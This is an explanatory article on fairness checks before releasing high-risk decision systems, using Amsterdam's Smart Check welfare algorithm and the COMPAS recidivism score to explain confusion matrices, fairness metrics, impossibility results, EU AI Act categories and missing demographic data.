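# Fairness checks before the release of high-risk AI systems

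## What is a fairness check before release, and which systems face one?

A fairness check measures whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men, or citizens and foreigners. Companies and public bodies run these checks on software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or release from jail. If the check is done before release, the owner can correct or drop the system before it affects any applicants.

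Amsterdam went through this with Smart Check, a program it built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which investigative journalists obtained the city's code and test results, reports that the program computed a risk score for each application from 15 pieces of information. Any application that scored above 0.56 was flagged for investigation, but not automatically refused. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee first checked whether the application merited investigation, another investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Still, investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, even when the applicant has made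 no mistake.

None of the 15 inputs recorded sex or ethnic background. The designers knew the program could still discriminate, because other facts about a person can act as proxies for characteristics nobody recorded. To check its results, the city ran the program on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data and retrained the program before trying it on live applications in 2023. It shelved the project that November.

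### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Smart Check scored applications and flagged those above 0.56. This cut-off is the decision threshold, the score above which a system flags or selects a person. The owner can change it without retraining the system. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer people and puts fewer innocent people under investigation, but it also misses more faulty applications.

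To be trained and tested, the program also needed a label, the recorded outcome it tries to predict. In this case, the label recorded whether staff had judged an application worth investigating. The city admitted that staff applied it subjectively, and Lighthouse Reports points out that caseworkers may have been more likely to apply it wrongly to non-Dutch applicants. A fairness check compares the program's flags with the labels, so any such error affects the result.

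The comparison puts every person into one of four cells, and the resulting table is a confusion matrix. Lighthouse Reports published several rates for the original version of Smart Check, from which one can work back to the cells. Rounded, for every 100 applicants in each group, they come to this:

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positive) | 21 | 35 |
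| Flagged, but nothing wrong (false positive) | 14 | 18 |
| Not flagged, and nothing wrong (true negative) | 39 | 23 |
| Not flagged, though worth investigating (false negative) | 26 | 24 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. It was 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 59 percent for the others. Both figures are far above the share of beneficiaries that caseworkers flagged in the city's ordinary work, which was about 7 percent. The city had built its training data from past investigations, more than half of which carried the label.

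Among applicants with nothing wrong, the program flagged 14 of 53 Dutch applicants and 18 of 41 non-Dutch applicants, which gives false positive rates of about 26 and 44 percent. The program did worse with the non-Dutch on this measure, but slightly worse with the Dutch on precision, the share of flags that were right. Precision was three in five for Dutch applicants and two in three for non-Dutch ones. The city settled on a different measure, the wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group (14 against 18), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

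Overall accuracy would have hidden all of this. The Australian Government's *Statement 6*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, gives the example of a cancer detector that is 90 percent accurate on average but performs poorly for a minority. The usual remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group, but this would have missed the problem with Smart Check, which correctly assessed 60 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 58 of every 100 others. The large difference between the groups was in the kind of mistake the program made.

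### Bias, gaps and discrimination

People use the word "bias" for at least three things, which a fairness check has to distinguish. In statistics, an estimate is biased when it errs consistently in one direction, and such an error need not produce any difference between groups. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies, lists statistical bias among the sources of unwanted bias in AI, along with faulty labels and unrepresentative samples. Smart Check probably had this kind of bias against all applicants, because it learned from a file in which faulty applications were far more common than in real life.

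A system can flag two groups at different rates without making any errors. If 47 percent of one group and 59 percent of another really had made mistakes, a flawless system would flag exactly those percentages. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the system is for and how trustworthy the labels are.

Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and a measured gap between groups is only evidence for it. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for the US state's agencies, separates direct discrimination, such as lowering the scores of applicants of a certain race, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking factor such as a postal code correlates closely with race and produces worse outcomes for one group. Indirect discrimination does not require intent. It depends on how much worse the group fares, whether a legitimate necessity justifies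 the practice, and whether an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparity, none of which can be determined from a confusion matrix.

A system can be unlawful even if there is no gap between groups. The ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a private company that scans the faces of thousands of passers-by without safeguards. The regulator considers that equal accuracy across groups would not make this lawful or fair, because the company must first show that it should be processing the faces at all.

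The phrase "quantitative bias analysis" can also mislead anyone searching the literature, because two professions use it for different work. In AI it means measuring gaps between groups. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, for example, uses "bias analysis" for the stage at which developers apply fairness metrics to a model. Epidemiologists use the phrase for a method of estimating how far errors in the data have distorted a result. *Quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in unanchored population-adjusted indirect comparisons* traces this method to work by Cornfield and colleagues in 1959 on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

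The epidemiologist models the error itself, with parameters such as how often a questionnaire misses a true case and how often it records a false one. These values cannot be estimated from the observed data, as *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains, so researchers usually take them from outside sources such as validation studies and then recompute the result under each plausible set. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* applies the method to people who call themselves vegetarian, using 24-hour reports of what they ate as the reference.

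AI developers can use the epidemiologist's method. Suppose an investigator misjudged five of the 35 non-Dutch applicants whom the table counts as rightly flagged, and these five had done nothing wrong. The false positives would rise from 18 to 23, and the false positive rate from 44 to 50 percent. With even this modest error in the labels, the true gap would be noticeably wider than the one the city measured.

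### From employment tests to release conditions

Comparing groups in this way is older than machine learning. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests of every kind. Under their four-fifths rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects half the applicants from that group, it should select at least 40 percent from every other group. The Virginia guidebook, which still starts from this rule, calls it a screening tool and "not a safe harbor". A ratio below 80 percent calls for a justification, but reaching 80 percent does not guarantee that the test is legal.

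Lenders came under similar pressure in 1974, when a US law banned discrimination in credit. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and concluded that lenders' programmes are probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit dedicated to this work. The paper attributes the programmes mainly to supervision. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's practices whether or not they suspect a problem, while the employment regulator depends almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer has wronged them, and few rejected applicants are in a position to know whether they were.

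The subject reached a wider public in May 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS is a commercial score, from 1 to 10, for the risk that a criminal defendant will offend again. Reporters at the US news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and followed 7,214 of them for two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as a flag and any new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had been rated low-risk.

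Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the score was unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica's own table supports this: 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica did not contest the figure in its reply, but argued that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal sees the score differently from the judge who uses it. The Smart Check table shows the same conflict. Here too the base rates differed, at 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and when base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise both measures.

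*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had made an error in assembling their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the story's best-known finding stands.

After 2016, much of the research focused on defining and comparing such measures. Official guidance has since begun to attach consequences to them. The 2021 ISO/IEC report included a section on acceptance criteria alongside its catalogue of metrics, and the newer government frameworks make the test a condition of release.

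### What makes a check a release gate

A release gate is a rule that a system may not go into use until it passes a stated test or a named person accepts the result. Under the Virginia guidebook, an agency sets limits for disparities, tests the system, and documents any that exceed them. If the agency cannot find a legal justification for a disparity, it cannot deploy the system until it has fixed the problem. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government departments, senior officials and governance boards make "go/no-go decisions based on evidence", which leaves more to judgment.

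A fairness result can also be reported in a pre-release check without affecting whether the system is approved. *RISED* (2026) is a proposed test protocol for decision-support software in fields such as healthcare. Eight of its criteria, including comparisons between subgroups, lead to a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and a fail blocks approval until someone has found the cause. Two more, under the heading "Equity", are diagnostic only and cannot block approval. Alsayed (2026) argues in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* that this is generally true of the field, which has plenty of metric reports, audits and dashboards but little that directly governs whether a system is ready. Alsayed works at an AI assurance firm and so stands to gain from this view, but it is a fair description of reports that nobody has to act on.

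Audits use the same calculations as a pre-release check, but on systems already in use. ProPublica's analysis was an audit, published two to three years after the county had scored the defendants. Sometimes an outside audit is the first time anyone has measured a system's bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

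An impact assessment is mainly a written account of what a system is for, whom it might harm and what safeguards exist. For Smart Check, Amsterdam completed one assessment on data protection and another on human rights, and its register lists both separately from the bias analysis. An official can name discrimination as a risk in such a document without counting any false positives. Virginia's agencies, however, enter their fairness figures in a section of their impact assessment.

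Monitoring starts once the system is running. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act of 2024, distinguishes it from testing. Testing data serve to confirm a system's performance before it reaches the market, while post-market monitoring gathers experience from use to find out whether the provider needs to correct anything. Monitoring covers the people the system is actually used on, which no earlier test can fully do, but by then the system's mistakes have consequences.

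### Which systems count as high-risk, and who answers for them

A high-risk system is generally one that people use for decisions with serious effects on others, in areas such as hiring, credit, benefits, policing or medical care. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two categories of high-risk system under the AI Act. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product. The second is systems on the Annex III list, which covers eight areas according to ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The duties for systems on the list apply from 2 December 2027,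 after a postponement that the National Law Review describes.

A system in one of these areas can fall outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. A tool like Smart Check, which scores individual applicants on their income, assets and housing, would presumably count as profiling, so a city could not rely on the exception by arguing that the tool merely advises and that staff take every decision.

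US lenders have no such list and rank their own models. Several people interviewed by Black and colleagues said that lenders first sort models by risk, ranking a model higher the more directly it affects a customer. Models used to decide on loans or set their price get the most thorough tests.

The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. Amsterdam was both. In Broward County the equivalent roles were separate, since Northpointe supplied COMPAS and the county used it. A provider in that position knows how its model works but may never see the people it will score, while the deployer sees those people but may not know how the model works. US credit law binds the institutions that lend to consumers but, as Black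 and colleagues note, not the vendors of credit scores, so a bank that buys a score has to answer for a model it did not build.

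## What does the analysis measure?

An analyst can compute most fairness measures from a confusion matrix for each group. Each measure uses different cells of the matrix, so it suits a different complaint about the system.

Suppose a city uses a system to flag benefit applications that contain a mistake, and tests it on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 20 percent of applicants made a mistake, compared with 10 percent in group B. In both groups, the system flags 80 percent of the applicants who made a mistake and 10 percent of those who didn't.

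| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Made a mistake, flagged (true positive) | 160 | 80 |
| Made a mistake, missed (false negative) | 40 | 20 |
| No mistake, flagged (false positive) | 80 | 90 |
| No mistake, left alone (true negative) | 720 | 810 |
| All flagged | 240 | 170 |

The system's error rates are the same in both groups, and yet two other common measures show a considerable gap.

### Selection rate and impact ratio

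The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags:

selection rate = (true positives + false positives) / everyone in the group

The selection rate is 24 percent in group A and 17 percent in group B. Dividing group B's rate by group A's gives an impact ratio of 0.71, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

This measure addresses the complaint that one group gets less of something good, or more of something bad, than another. The formula leaves out the true outcome, so the result does not depend on whether the system was right about the people concerned. An analyst can therefore use the measure even when nobody trusts the labels.

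The ratio depends on which result the analyst counts. If a flag led to a job interview, group B would be at a disadvantage, and the ratio would be 0.71. In the city's case a flag leads to an investigation, so group A is at a disadvantage, and the favourable result is not being flagged. The system leaves 76 percent of group A and 83 percent of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.92. The ratio is therefore below 0.8 when the analyst counts flags and well above it when the analyst counts people left unflagged, although the gap between the groups is seven percentage points in both cases. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the rule as a crude test that will often flag the wrong practices and miss others.

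Some analysts compare only people who are alike in a respect that may legitimately affect the decision, such as applicants with the same qualifications. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) lists this conditional version among its measures but points out that deciding what counts as legitimate is a value judgment. For example, if postal code is a proxy for ethnic origin, comparing people within the same postal code may hide most of the gap between ethnic groups, even though the gap still affects people's lives.

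### False positive and false negative rates

Error rates start from what was true of each person:

false positive rate (FPR) = false positives / everyone without a mistake

false negative rate (FNR) = false negatives / everyone with a mistake

In the example, the FPR is 80 out of 800 in group A and 90 out of 900 in group B, so 10 percent in both. The FNR is 20 percent in both. The share of true cases that the system catches is the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 − FNR, or 80 percent. (Amsterdam's preferred measure, the wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group, would come to 8 and 9 percent.)

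An applicant who is investigated despite filling in the form correctly can complain of a false positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that a gap between groups is wrong here because people without the predicted outcome get worse scores in one group than in another, though they have done nothing to warrant them. False negatives matter more when a flag brings help. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring to students who an algorithm predicts will fail ninth grade. The student with a complaint there is the one who needed tutoring but wasn't offered it.

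*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how a gap in false positive rates affects penalties. Suppose defendants rated high-risk get the longer of two penalties and all others get the shorter. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is then the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. For example, if a high-risk rating added 100 days in jail, ProPublica's rates for Broward County imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 22 more days in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend.

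### Precision and calibration

Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), starts from the flag and looks at how often it was right:

PPV = true positives / everyone flagged

In group A, 160 of 240 flags (67 percent) were correct, compared with 80 of 170 (47 percent) in group B. An investigator who opens a flagged file from group B will therefore find nothing wrong more than half the time. Grazioso and colleagues describe the share of correct flags as reflecting the decision-maker's perspective, whereas selection rates and error rates reflect that of the person being assessed. But flagged applicants from group B also have grounds for complaint, because they face the same investigation on weaker evidence.

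Calibration is the corresponding measure for scores. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group:

P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B), for every s

Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter version of calibration, in which the score must also equal the frequency of the outcome among people with that score. For example, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent must have the outcome. If a score is not calibrated, the people who use it have an incentive to interpret it differently for different groups.

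Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision. Suppose everyone whom the city flags has a score of either 40 or 80 percent, and both scores are accurate in both groups. If 160 of the 240 flagged people in group A have the higher score, but only 30 of the 170 in group B do, then precision is about 67 percent in group A and 47 percent in group B. Precision is lower in group B because a larger share of its flagged people have scores just above the threshold.

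*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) links these measures to individual welfare. It shows that, under certain conditions, equal error rates are equivalent to freedom from envy, and equal precision is equivalent to freedom from prejudice.

### Changing only the protected trait

None of these figures tells an applicant from group A whether the system would have flagged her if she had belonged to group B. To find out, a tester copies her file, changes only the protected characteristic and runs the system again. If d(x) is the decision on a file x, the requirement is

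d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in the protected characteristic

The tester changes a protected attribute, such as sex or race, in each file and reports the share of files for which the decision changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the term anti-classification for the requirement that decisions not depend on protected attributes. This requirement addresses the complaint of someone treated worse because of who they are.

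A system that has no input for the protected characteristic passes automatically. Smart Check would have passed for ethnic background, despite its gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A tester could also change the proxies for it, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly every commonly used variable correlates to some degree with a protected characteristic. Some of these variables, such as education in hiring, may be good grounds for a decision.

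A fair tool can also fail the test. COMPAS ignored sex. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who relied on the score would have detained some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, which fail the test but are fairer to women than a tool that passes it.

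### Why the measures conflict

The gap in precision in the city's system follows from the base rates. Write N for the number of people in a group and p for its base rate. There are pN true cases, and the system catches TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; in group A, where two flags in three are correct, that is one wrong flag for every two correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

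FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.10. Chouldechova used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. Applying it to the base rates, precision and false negative rates that ProPublica reported gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent, almost exactly what the reporters found.

The factor p/(1 − p) depends only on the group, and the developer cannot change it. If it differs between two groups while PPV and TPR are equal, FPR has to differ. Suppose the city required 67 percent precision in group B as well, while still catching 80 percent of the mistakes. The system could then wrongly flag only 40 of the 900 correct applicants in group B, or 4.4 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A. It would flag 120 people in group B in total, so the impact ratio would fall from 0.71 to 0.50.

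There are two exceptions: the base rates are equal, or the system produces no false positives, as with a perfect system. With no false positives, PPV is 1, so the right-hand side is zero whatever p is.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. Let y be the average score of those who have the outcome and x that of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so that (1 − p)x + py = p. In the example this gives

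0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group A

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 for group B

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means everyone who made a mistake scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. All three conditions can hold only if the score is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a caseworker's estimates as well as an algorithm's.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates in the same way. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. When the error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. To close this gap while keeping the error rates equal, the city would have to make TPR equal to FPR. The system would then flag the innocent at the same rate as the guilty, which is no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026)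 gives a short proof that any two of the three families (equal selection rates, equal error rates, and calibration) conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is useless or perfect. It also notes that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s.

### What the impossibility results leave open

These results rule out exact equality on all the measures at once, but narrowing one gap does not necessarily widen another. Suppose an earlier version of the city's system had wrongly flagged 180 correct applicants in group B, perhaps because the developers had little data on that group. The false positive rates would have been 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and precision would have been 67 and 31 percent. If better data reduced the 180 errors to 90, the false positive rates would be equal and the gap in precision would fall from 36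 points to 20. The city would face a real conflict between the measures only after that. A poor system can often be improved on several measures, so the theorem does not justify leaving it alone.

Most people also don't ask for exact equality. Bell and colleagues allowed each measure to differ between groups by a few percentage points, and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfied all three limits. On their grid of whole percentages, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. They found more when the base rates were near 50 percent than when they were near 10 or 20 percent.

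The city could meet the tolerance with a better system. If the system still caught 80 percent of the mistakes but wrongly flagged only 40 correct applicants in group A and 18 in group B, precision would be 80 percent for group A and 82 percent for group B, and the false positive rates would be 5 and 2 percent. No gap would exceed 3 points. But a correct applicant in group A would still be two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, which is easy to overlook when the rates are low and the tolerance is set in percentage points.

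Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which nearly equal measures require nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This version describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, so it does not contradict a result obtained with a tolerance as large as 5 points.

Bell and colleagues then looked for acceptable selections of people in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44 percent for women and 49 percent for men, they found an acceptable selection no matter what share of people they selected. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban students, they found none at any share. The search used the true outcomes, which a real system has to predict, so the results don't show that a developer could build a model to find an acceptable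 selection, even where one exists.

The theorems are also no reason to treat all the measures as equally good. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Corbett-Davies and Goel read the results mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria, which would make the results much less troubling.

### Which measure is right?

Equal selection rates are appealing when a system hands out opportunities and the labels reflect past prejudice. If managers used to underrate women, a hiring model that matches their ratings perfectly is still unfair, and neither error rates nor precision will reveal it. The usual objection is that even a perfectly accurate system would fail the test whenever base rates really differ. If a disease is more common in one sex, for example, a doctor does not want to diagnose it equally often in both. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to employment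 and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

Corbett-Davies and Goel made the best-known case against equal error rates. In their view, fairness depends on whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone, which can be seen only in cases close to the threshold. An error rate also averages over people far from the threshold, so it varies with how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose the police start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences, and the courts release all of them before trial. This adds people who were not detained and did not reoffend, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls even though the system has become no fairer to them.

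Forcing the rates to be equal can also do harm. Using the Broward County data on violent reoffending, Corbett-Davies and Goel started from a rule of detaining anyone with a risk of 25 percent or more. The optimal way to equalise false positive rates was to detain white defendants from a risk of 17 percent and Black defendants from 31 percent. One could also equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until their scores were barely better than chance, but then which Black defendants were detained would depend largely on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

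They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics if that helps, and applying one threshold to all. The threshold comes from the costs. Detaining someone is worthwhile when

risk ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

so if preventing a crime is worth twice what a detention costs, the threshold is 50 percent. This is an attractive rule, but it assumes that detention costs everyone the same and that the risk estimates are right. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge both problems. Black and white people who commit the same minor offence do not face the same chance of arrest, for example, and a model trained on arrests will then overstate the risk of Black defendants. A single threshold carries that error straight into the decisions.

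Defenders of precision and calibration argue that it is hard to know what to do with a score of 7 if it means one thing for Black defendants and another for white defendants. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that this concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that in ordinary hiring nobody thinks a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. If a system errs towards suspicion with one group and towards leniency with another, this suggests, but does not prove, that the data are biased or that the system is compounding an earlier injustice.

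*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that, of the statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness, because a plainly fair algorithm can violate all the others. In its example, people are in one of two rooms, and each holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm predicts heads whenever the marked chance is above one half. No one could predict better, and the predictions don't depend on the room. For illustration, suppose half the coins in the first room have a 90 percent chance of heads and half have a 10 percent chance, while in the second room the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Half the coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Still, the false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, and precision is 90 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second.

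Critics of this argument, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system. But they say that the coin example does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use, and that the criteria may be necessary for some of these. The example is unusual because the algorithm knows every coin's true chance, while a model like Smart Check has to estimate the risk from limited information and doubtful labels. Hedden allows that a gap can be evidence of unfairness, which is close to Hellman's position. Probably the most useful point in the debate for someone running a fairness check is that a gap is a reason to look for a cause, which may turn out to be harmless.

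The choice of measure depends on how a flag affects people and how reliable the labels are. False positive rates matter most when a flag burdens innocent people, and false negative rates matter most when a flag brings help. Selection rates are the natural choice when the system distributes opportunities or when the labels may be unreliable. Precision matters whenever someone has to act on the flag.

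Matsui Smola and Smola show that testing every criterion cannot certify a system as fair, so an owner still has to choose which ones to test. If the data of two groups differ at all, then for any finite list of criteria that the system meets, there is another that it violates. In practice, the remaining violations may not matter much. On the COMPAS data, two well-chosen criteria left a difference between the groups too small to measure.

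### Rankings, several classes and many groups

Many systems do not give a yes-or-no answer. A recruiter's tool may rank applicants without any threshold. For rankings, analysts often use the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it:

AUC = P(score of a person with the outcome > score of a person without it)

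A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending in Broward County, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked people about equally well within each group. But adding ten points to every score in one group would move that group up the combined list without changing either AUC. The analyst therefore also has to compare the groups directly. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, compare average scores among people with the same outcome. If a recruiter interviews only the top 50 people, the fiftieth place acts as a threshold, and all the usual measures apply to the shortlist.

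Other systems sort people into several classes, such as credit tiers or levels of medical urgency. Grazioso and colleagues extend the measures to this case. For selection rates, the analyst calculates the share of each group that the system puts into each class, and reports the largest gap:

largest gap = max over classes k and groups a, b of | P(class k | group a) − P(class k | group b) |

Error rates and precision have similar versions. The common shortcut is to pick one class, merge the rest and run an ordinary two-way test. Grazioso and colleagues compared the two methods on data about income and education and on data about students who drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. The shortcut usually understated the gap, by up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and occasionally overstated it.

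The full comparison can find a larger gap than a two-way test partly because it takes the largest gap across all classes. In the income data, a two-way test on the class with low income and low education found a gap of 0.05 in selection rates between women and men, while the full comparison found 0.32. A two-way test on people with low income and high education also found 0.32, so testing each class in turn and keeping the largest result would have found the same gap. Two-way tests lose more information about error rates, because merging classes also merges different mistakes. Once "dropout" and "enrolled" are a single class, wrongly predicting that a graduate will drop out counts as the same error as wrongly predicting continued enrolment.

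Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss unequal treatment of combined groups. A hiring tool that chose all the Black men and white women and nobody else could still select half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants. Tests on sex or race alone would then find equal selection rates. Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix the result. The remedy is to test the combinations as well, but their number multiplies with each added characteristic, and many of the groups are tiny. Bell and colleagues also show that base rates differ at least as much between combined groups as between the broader ones, which makes it harder to satisfy several fairness measures together.

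### Can equal averages hide unfair treatment of individuals?

Even a comparison of every combination only compares averages, which can be equal for bad reasons. The city could give everyone in group A a score of 20 percent and everyone in group B a score of 10 percent. These scores match the groups' base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 15 percent, the city would investigate everyone in group A and no one in group B.

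Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a more realistic case, in which a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants scores people only by postal code and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. This is close to redlining, a discriminatory lending practice that is illegal in the United States. A careless bank could produce the same result by leaving out information that would have helped good borrowers.

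Some methods for equalising error rates make the problem worse by drawing each person's threshold at random. Two applicants from the same group with identical files can then get different decisions, and the equalised average benefits neither of them.

The alternative is individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012. It holds that similar people should get similar treatment. Few people disagree with this principle, but applying it requires a measure of similarity. For example, someone has to decide whether two applicants are alike if they have the same income, or only if they also have the same number of children and the same rent. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that treating like cases alike is an empty precept until someone decides which likenesses count. Dwork and colleagues say that the measure has to come from outside their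 theory, and in practice people seldom agree on one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's single threshold can be seen as one answer, with estimated risk as the measure of similarity. It would reveal the problem with the bank that gives a careful borrower and a reckless one in the same street the same risk score, but only if the examiner knows what information the bank left out, which no confusion matrix shows. Group measures have the practical advantage that an outsider can compute them from decisions and outcomes without access to the model, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

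## What if group membership or the true outcome is not known?

An analyst needs to know each person's group and true outcome to fill in a confusion matrix for each group. Many organisations know neither. Amsterdam could compare Dutch applicants with others because it had data on their nationality, but many residents with a migrant background are Dutch citizens, so that comparison shows only part of any gap between ethnic groups.

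US lenders usually have even less information about group membership, because the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in credit, generally forbid them to ask about race, except for mortgages. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for organisations that want to monitor their own fairness. Health insurers lack the data because it is expensive to collect and patients are reluctant to state their race for fear of discrimination, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*.

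### Surveys, third parties and surnames

The most direct substitute is a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the city example, the system wrongly flags 80 of the 800 correct applicants in group A, or 10 percent. Suppose 60 percent of the applicants who weren't flagged answer the survey, but only 30 percent of the wrongly flagged do, because they now distrust the city. The answers then cover 432 people who weren't flagged and 24 who were, so the false positive rate appears to be about 5 percent. If group B also has a true rate of 10 percent, but its flagged and unflagged applicants respond at the same rate, the survey correctly shows 10 percent for that group, and the city sees a gap that doesn't exist. A minimum response rate, such as the 70 percent rule of Britain's benefits department, limits this error but doesn't rule it out.

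Missing answers can also change which version of a system an audit recommends. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that this recommendation may change by chance even when every answer is present, so it compares the effect of missing data with the variation between repeated runs on complete data.

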